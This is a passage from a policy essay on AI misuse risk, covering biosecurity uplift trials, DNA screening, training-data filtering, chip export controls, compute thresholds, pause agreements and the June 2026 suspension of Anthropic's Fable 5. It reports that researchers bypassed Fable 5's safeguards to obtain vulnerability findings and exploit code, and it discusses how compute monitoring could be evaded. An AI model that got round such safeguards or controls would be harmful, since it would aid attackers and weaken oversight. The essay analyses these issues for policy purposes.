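So few participants finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The 95 percent interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The participants with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated the uplift on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of 2025 may therefore have helped a little, but an effect as large as the fourfold uplift on computer tasks is unlikely. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both studies, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

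In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a larger effect of fivefold uplift.

### Hands-on skill or bad advice?

Some people took the trial as evidence that tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from doing laboratory work, is a strong barrier to misuse. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) provides evidence for the second view. The researchers reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models for SecureBio and RAND.

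One task began with a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed this step. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the laboratory work looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked, which raises the laboratory success rate from 21 to 41 percent. The models had often given wrong advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

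Sixty people in the AI group requested materials for this task. If all of them had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed it instead of 12. The number would probably be lower, because people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. This task was also only one in the core sequence. Still, the trial is weak evidence about what novices could do with the models of late 2026, and a new trial might well find more uplift.

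Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience as a safeguard. The trial partly supports this argument, since five people completed the core sequence in eight weeks without any AI. But 94 percent of all participants failed, even though they had an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials to choose from. Someone working in secret would have to acquire these without attracting attention.

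Trials of novices are also weak evidence about people who already have laboratory training. Bengio and colleagues describe an unresolved debate over whether AI mainly brings novices into the field or makes existing experts more efficient. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic could find and block these users only because it runs the model itself.

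### Specialised models need little compute

One server with eight H100s could do the 10^20 operations that AlphaFold's training took, the example Pilz and colleagues chose, in about nine hours.

The largest biological models have come to use far more training compute since then. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 operations. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, a genome model from 2025 with 40 billion parameters, took about 2 × 10^24, six to seven times as many as GPT-3. Leading biological models therefore no longer need just a thousandth of GPT-3's compute, although many narrower tools still need very little.

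The conclusion that chip controls can't stop such models mostly holds. A data centre just below the licensing threshold in the November 2026 remote-access rule could train Evo 2 in about three months. A control that limited a developer's largest training run to 10^25 operations would still allow five times the compute used to train Evo 2. The Arc Institute has also published Evo 2's weights, so nobody needs to repeat the training to use the model.

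President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI treated biological models as a special case. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reporting rule would have let the government know who was training these models, but it would not have prevented anyone from training them.

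It is less clear how much these tools add to the danger. Bengio and colleagues mention an experiment in which a biological model designed a substantially modified virus from scratch, but that virus infects only bacteria. Designs from such tools often fail and need laboratory testing, so the tools mainly help people who already have a laboratory. Language-model agents can now operate some of these tools for less skilled users, but there is little research on how much difference this makes.

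Few developers restrict access to their biological tools. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that 23 percent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. A second study, which covered 375 tools, found that only 3 percent had any safeguards.

### Screening DNA orders

A design on a computer does no harm until somebody turns it into physical material. Biologists often order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can check each order for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening applies whichever AI model the customer used and whoever trained it, so falling compute costs don't weaken it the way they weaken chip controls. It also applies to lone extremists and small groups, whom chip export rules hardly affect.

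DNA manufacturers in the United States began screening orders voluntarily, according to Hopkins (2026), *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. A new federal policy now covers federally funded science. Congress would have to extend it to other buyers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit. While screening remains partly voluntary, someone seeking dangerous DNA could order it from the least careful supplier.

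The proposed Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act was moving slowly through Congress in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed it, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the organisers. Nvidia, the main chip supplier, has not given chip controls similar support.

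An American law would not bind manufacturers in other countries. Hopkins describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that the United States could make screening a condition of selling in its market. Foreign companies would then have a commercial reason to screen, even without a treaty. Hopkins also warns that companies could gain too much influence over the rules, and says the rules must be able to change as the technology does.

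### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection once its weights are public. Developers can instead keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge must then teach it the subject, which is harder than stopping it from refusing.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed documents related to biological threats from the training text, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the training compute and did not measurably harm the models' other abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times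 as much retraining as models with earlier protections.

That amount of retraining takes only about nine hours on one H100. The experiment shows that filtering resists tampering on a small budget, but it does not show what a government laboratory could do with more data and time. Chip controls would make little difference to such a laboratory. Filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool.

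It is also uncertain how well the method would work for much larger models, which might infer some of the missing knowledge from the rest of biology. Filters that removed more would make the models less useful for developing vaccines and treatments, which requires much of the same knowledge.

Some developers of specialised models have taken a similar approach. For example, the Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from Evo 2's training data. Bengio and colleagues caution that many such safeguards have not been thoroughly tested.

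Filtering is cheap, but not every open-weight developer uses it against biological risks. Reflection AI filtered Beam's training text for duplicates, personal information and explicit content, and says it will add filters for individual harms in future. Beam scored highest of the 13 models on the pathogen test, though by a very small margin. Even if every developer adopted strict filters now, those 13 models would remain available.

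### Why a month of delay matters more in biology

Biological defences take much longer to prepare than software updates, which can be ready within days. The first authorised Covid-19 vaccine arrived in record time, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and people in many countries waited much longer for a dose. Open-weight models usually catch up with closed ones in less than eleven months.

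Having the better model also helps defenders less in biology than in software. Vaccine developers can't prepare for every possible pathogen, and with a better model they still have to test a vaccine on people and manufacture it.

Some defences work against many pathogens at once. Bengio and colleagues list cleaner indoor air, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and better disease surveillance. These take years to develop and install, so a few extra months would cover only a small part of the work. The months are still valuable because a single successful attack could kill a great many people, and better defences later would not undo that.

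Chip controls account for very few of these months. Models can already give expert-level answers about virology, and most specialised models are too small for the controls to stop. The controls could still delay a more dangerous capability, such as reliably guiding a novice through the whole process of making a weapon, if only a frontier model can provide it. By the earlier estimate, a tenfold cut in compute would then delay a developer such as Zhipu by about a year. The developer's decision whether to publish the weights would matter at least as much.

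Governments may also learn about such a capability too late to use the delay. Hong and colleagues began their trial in late June 2025 and published the results in February 2026, almost eight months later. Open-weight models can catch up with the leading models in about that time. A government that waited for a trial to show clear uplift might get the result just as an equally capable model became public.

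## What can a limited delay be used for, and which other controls could extend it?

A chip control that delays a dangerous capability by a year may be worthwhile if people use that year to prepare. Supporters who hold this view think chip policy can determine when a capability spreads and who has it first, but not whether it spreads. Other supporters value the controls for the lead they give the United States, and some critics want to loosen them. People who want to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach indefinitely accept that this would take far more than chip controls.

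### Delay as preparation time

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Toner was responding to proposals to keep misusable models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. She agrees that some people would attempt catastrophic attacks, but expects these measures to become more intrusive and less effective every year. She compares the problem to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch mines and enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

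Toner would use the buffer to make society harder to hurt. Governments could help power and water companies rework their security, and software makers could build the newest models into defensive tools before attackers have models that are equally good. Against biological attacks, she suggests DNA-order screening, vaccines that work against many strains, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. Many of these measures don't involve AI. Toner says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers them only as examples. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to limiting what models can do.

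Defenders can make use of the delay only if several things happen before the capability is widely available. Somebody has to notice that a frontier model has it. Defenders need a measure they can put in place within months, and a government or company has to require it or pay for it. The measure then has to reach the people an attacker would target, including hospitals and small utilities with no staff to spare.

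The useful part of the buffer starts only when somebody notices the capability, so faster testing can lengthen it, as chip controls do. If the researchers who ran the laboratory trial of novices had published within three months of starting, instead of almost eight, the useful part would have been about five months longer. If training requirements fall tenfold a year, officials would have to cut followers' compute by a factor of about 2.6 to gain the same five months from chip controls. Toner's two ways to extend the buffer are better forecasting and limited nonproliferation, such as holding back open releases for a year or two.

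Defenders' record of using such delays is mixed so far. In computer security, they used their months with Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws, but it is unclear how many they fixed. In biology, Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens. By late 2026 open-weight models were beating experts on virology tests, but Congress still had not required screening of every DNA order. Screening is fairly cheap and needs no new science, so a longer delay would not have helped much unless Congress had used it to pass such a requirement.

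Toner concedes that the strategy could fail even if governments try hard. Several threats might arrive at once, or critical infrastructure might prove too hard to secure in time. A new technique might also suddenly make publicly available models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Booz Allen's experiment with Claude Sonnet suggests this could happen, since adding attack software raised the model from 15th place to level with the leader.

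### Controls as a way to keep a lead

Many supporters of chip controls don't claim that the controls can deny anyone a fixed capability. Speakers for FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, argued at an April 2026 briefing described in its *Secure Line Readout* (2026) that compute is power, and that the United States and its allies still decide who can build frontier AI on a large scale. They cited an indictment over more than $2.5 billion worth of diverted Nvidia servers as evidence that Chinese buyers badly want the chips and that enforcement needs to improve.

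The same day, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House panel that selling China the best AI chips was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race (Bloomberg Law, *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China*, 2026). The comparison fits a contest in which being first matters, because a rocket sold mid-race could decide the outcome even if the buyer could have built one a few years later. It fits a terrorist with an old open-weight model much less well. Bresnick (2026) warns in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that relaxing the controls may sacrifice a long-term advantage for short-term stability in relations with Beijing.

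Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and his co-author Tal Feldman argue that the right policy depends on whether AI is accelerating toward superintelligence or will plateau for a long time, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). If it is accelerating, they want the United States to tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain as far as it can enforce them.

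The weak point of this position is that the lead would still be short. By the earlier estimates, strict enforcement might extend it from about seven months to nine. Whether that is worth the lost sales and the dispute with Beijing depends mostly on how much a country could do with a nine-month lead in automated AI research, which nobody has tested.

People who care only about preparation also have a reason to want the lead. Defenders had a few months with Mythos Preview because the first developer to build such a model chose to withhold it. If that developer had published the weights at once, defenders would have had no buffer. A lead therefore protects people in this way when the leading developers withhold dangerous models, whichever country they are in.

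### The case for loosening the controls

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives three reasons why chips are no longer a permanent choke point. Smugglers evade the rules, better algorithms let developers get more from each chip, and countries increasingly gain from using smaller models rather than from owning the largest one. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model cheaply despite the controls.

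DeepSeek is a weak example of efficiency gains undermining chip controls, because its chips matched the H100's arithmetic speed and its savings were ordinary for the time. Efficiency gains are also a much stronger argument against controls meant to deny a capability than against controls meant to keep a lead, since better methods help the leader too.

Brookings argued in February 2026 that AI scaling had "hit a wall" and that the case for the tightest controls therefore no longer applied. Less than six weeks later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and by November METR found that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. Brookings's argument depended on superintelligence being distant, so the same reasoning now gives some support to keeping controls tight. Brookings also objected that Zhipu's GLM-5 runs on Chinese chips and that strict controls cut American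 suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market, and these objections don't depend on a plateau in AI progress.

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further and argue that denial sped up China's progress by forcing it to build a cheap, open and self-sufficient alternative. They say the gap narrowed during three years of controls, though it has shown no clear trend since early 2025. They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, to about 61 percent of usage among the top models. This growth shows that customers like cheap models that are good enough, but it is poor evidence about who has the best model.

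Beijing discouraged its own laboratories from buying H200s after Washington had approved limited sales, which is the most awkward fact Graylin and Rosenwasser raise for supporters of chip controls. They conclude that China is not sprinting toward artificial general intelligence. China may instead be accepting slower progress now to build up its own chip industry. Either way, an American licence rule has little effect on sales of a chip that the Chinese government does not want its companies to buy.

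None of these critics offers a way to keep a dangerous capability from spreading. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that the question is shifting from whether adversaries can obtain compute to whether people can harden and monitor the systems they deploy. Chatham House comes closest to offering a way to limit the spread, and proposes three layers of control. Governments would set compute thresholds for training, restrict which queries people can run on advanced models and on what scale, and check the identity of anyone who uses frontier systems through the cloud. Evading all three would be harder than evading one. But the second and third work only while someone other than the user runs the model or owns the chips, and a compute threshold becomes less effective unless governments keep lowering it.

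### Why compute thresholds have to fall

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the option of restraining AI development. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose main concern is AI systems escaping human control. His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any that could automate AI research and so help build a more dangerous one.

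The plan Barnett examines would ban training runs above a compute threshold. Owners of all but the smallest clusters would move their chips into monitored data centres, and inspectors would track every new chip from the factory. States would verify one another's compliance. Barnett focuses on training because it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run one.

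Better algorithms undermine the plan by reducing the computation needed to train a dangerous model. Once a run below the threshold can produce one, governments have to lower the threshold, and eventually the run fits on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. The table shows how fast this could happen for a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today. Each entry is the number of H100s that could train it in three months at 40 percent of their peak speed.

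| Years from now | Requirement falls 3-fold a year | Requirement falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 1,100 | 320 |
| 2 | 350 | 32 |
| 3 | 120 | 3 |

Monitoring every cluster of 3,200 chips would involve a limited number of companies and governments, but a university department or a small firm could own a cluster of 32 chips, which is four servers. The small clusters in the lower right of the table will probably become sufficient later than shown, because new methods save less compute in small runs. Even at the threefold rate, though, the cluster needed falls to 120 chips within three years.

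Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A fast gaming card performs roughly 2 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so in a year at 40 percent of that speed it could carry out about 2.5 × 10^21 operations. A training requirement of 10^25 operations would fall to that level in 3.6 years at the tenfold annual rate and 7.5 years at the threefold rate. Limited memory would probably push the date back, because training usually takes about 16 bytes for each parameter and a card with 32 gigabytes therefore has room for only about two billion parameters. Running a dangerous model at home will probably become possible well before training one does.

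Developers could also split a large run across many small clusters that each stay within the rules, which Barnett calls distributed training. Governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the permitted size again. They could also ask internet providers to look for the traffic this training produces, although a skilled opponent might disguise it.

### What the remedies would cost

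The most direct remedy is to restrict research that makes general AI more efficient, which would slow the fall in training requirements. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to hold back AI progress for more than a few months. Officials might track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He argues that few people can advance the frontier, which would make it hard to recruit them into a secret programme. But Magic's cheap pretraining run came from a company with relatively few chips, so officials would miss some of the relevant researchers if they looked only at the largest laboratories. Interviews will also achieve much less once AI systems can do the research.

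A second group of measures deals with chips. Barnett wants new chips to report their location continuously and to stop working if they can't prove where they are. The Chip Security Act, which was before Congress when Chatham House discussed it, is milder and would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. Barnett would also limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them toward renting from large data centres. Small laboratories would then depend on a few cloud companies, and those companies or the government could see more of what the laboratories do.

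Monitors would also have to tell training apart from inference without seeing everything a customer does. Barnett says the technology for this exists only as prototypes, which a hostile government might defeat. If states did not trust it, they could reveal everything that runs on their chips, or switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off. A shutdown would also end the economic benefits of running the AI systems people already use.

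Barnett argues that his immediate recommendations, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report capabilities, would cost relatively little and keep the option of a full regime open. That seems right for the reporting rules. The full regime would require far more. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear nonproliferation took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments could at least partly enforce it because a bomb depends on enriched uranium. Barnett points out that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections under the START arms treaties despite deep distrust, but the weapons being inspected did not take less material to build each year, whereas a given AI capability takes less and less computing power to reach.

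Barnett also admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will turn out to be the one governments should have stopped, and he concludes that governments should act early. This uncertainty is a good reason to take easy steps that would be hard to take later, such as recording where chips go before owners scatter them. It is a weaker reason to restrict research now, because it would justify restrictions at any date.

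### How long an agreement would have to work

An agreement between the United States and China to pause frontier development would also weaken with time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower that both stop advancing while their stock of chips keeps growing. Each can safely stay in the agreement only if it would have time to respond after discovering that the other had secretly resumed work. Gan calls this time the response window.

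In the model, a follower that breaks the agreement progresses at the speed

a · e^(γt) · φ + δ · (gap to the leader)

The first term is the follower's own research. It grows with installed compute at rate γ, and φ measures how much the follower's current AI speeds up the work. The second term is knowledge that spreads from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. During the pause the gap stays the same, but the first term keeps rising as new chips arrive, so the follower could catch up faster if it cheated later.

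In Gan's example, a follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Compute doubles every six months and the follower's research capacity doubles every year, so after two years of pause, catching up would take only 5.7 months. As the catch-up time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months and monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. If both sides also carry out verified safety research during the pause, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

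These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan takes the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and assumes how much each country values cooperation. The model also assumes the follower always takes 12 months to respond to a cheating leader. If that time shrinks too, the agreement fails sooner. The AI Futures Project's proposal for a pause from 2035 to 2040 would need an agreement that lasts 60 months, nearly twice as long as in Gan's case with cheap monitoring.

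According to the model, chip controls could make a pause agreement easier to police by keeping a rival's compute smaller, even if they don't deny it dangerous capabilities permanently. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Limiting new chips on both sides during the pause would prevent compute growth from shortening the catch-up time, though better algorithms would presumably still shorten it.

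### The June 2026 order on Claude

Developers and governments can also restrict access to the finished model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work.

On June 12 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). According to a blog essay in the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a notice that a particular export now needs a licence. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as the first time the United States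 had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips, since the government never enforced the 2025 framework.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the exploit code, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot. Anthropic ran these tests itself, in response to a complaint about its own model. But if the results are right, the order withheld a capability that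 anyone with enough hardware could already use without Anthropic's permission.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

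The episode shows that a government can cut off a hosted model on the day it sends a letter, whereas a chip rule may take years to hold a developer back. But nationality was a poor test of who might misuse the model. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal would have kept access and a foreign engineer at the company would have lost it. The order also interrupted the preparation that early access is supposed to allow. American defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks and foreign partners lost it for longer, although they could still use Anthropic's older models.

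A narrower rule would depend on knowing who the customers are. Anthropic linked tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to Chinese distillation, which shows how hard that is even for a company with a strong incentive to find them. Anthropic and several partners are also drafting a scale that would rate the severity of a safeguard failure by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. Under the first criterion, officials would have had to ask in June whether Kimi K2.7 could do the same thing.

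The legal basis is also unsettled. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that the weights of hosted models stay in the United States and only access crosses the border. An article in Lawfare finds it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. It adds that the export rules' definition of "technology" might cover some model answers, such as information needed to develop cyberattack tools.

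### Why published weights are out of reach

Once a model's weights are public, a licence requirement can't control who uses it, because nobody has to ask the developer for access. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, which takes a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. A government can order websites to remove the files, but this doesn't remove the copies people already have. Barnett adds that even a developer that never published a model could not prove to another country that it had deleted every copy, because training leaves many copies on many chips.

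Export controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods (Sherman 2026, *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*). American officials accepted this limit in the 2025 framework, which exempted open weights. They reasoned that the economic and social benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*). Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still help at the right choke points, even though developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

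A government that wants to stop a release has to act before it happens. In the United States, doing so could conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated computer code as protected speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. An American licensing system would also have little effect on the leading open-weight models, most of which come from China.

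Controlling only hosted models can push customers toward those open models. The day after the June order, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it, and advertised access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the release as a direct response to the order. Zhipu must have built the model long before, so the order can have influenced only its timing and marketing, but a foreign company that had just lost Fable 5 already had a strong reason to switch.

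By autumn there were signs that the supply of strong Chinese open-weight models might shrink. Fedasiuk (2026) predicted on October 1, in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. As of early December, the measured lag did not reflect such a change.

If Chinese developers do stop publishing their models, criminals and small groups would have to wait longer for new capabilities, while the Chinese state could presumably still use the closed models. The length of the delay depends on who publishes the next best model. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the delay could be substantial. In biology, it might be very short, because the American open-weight model Beam already does about as well as the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on virology tests.
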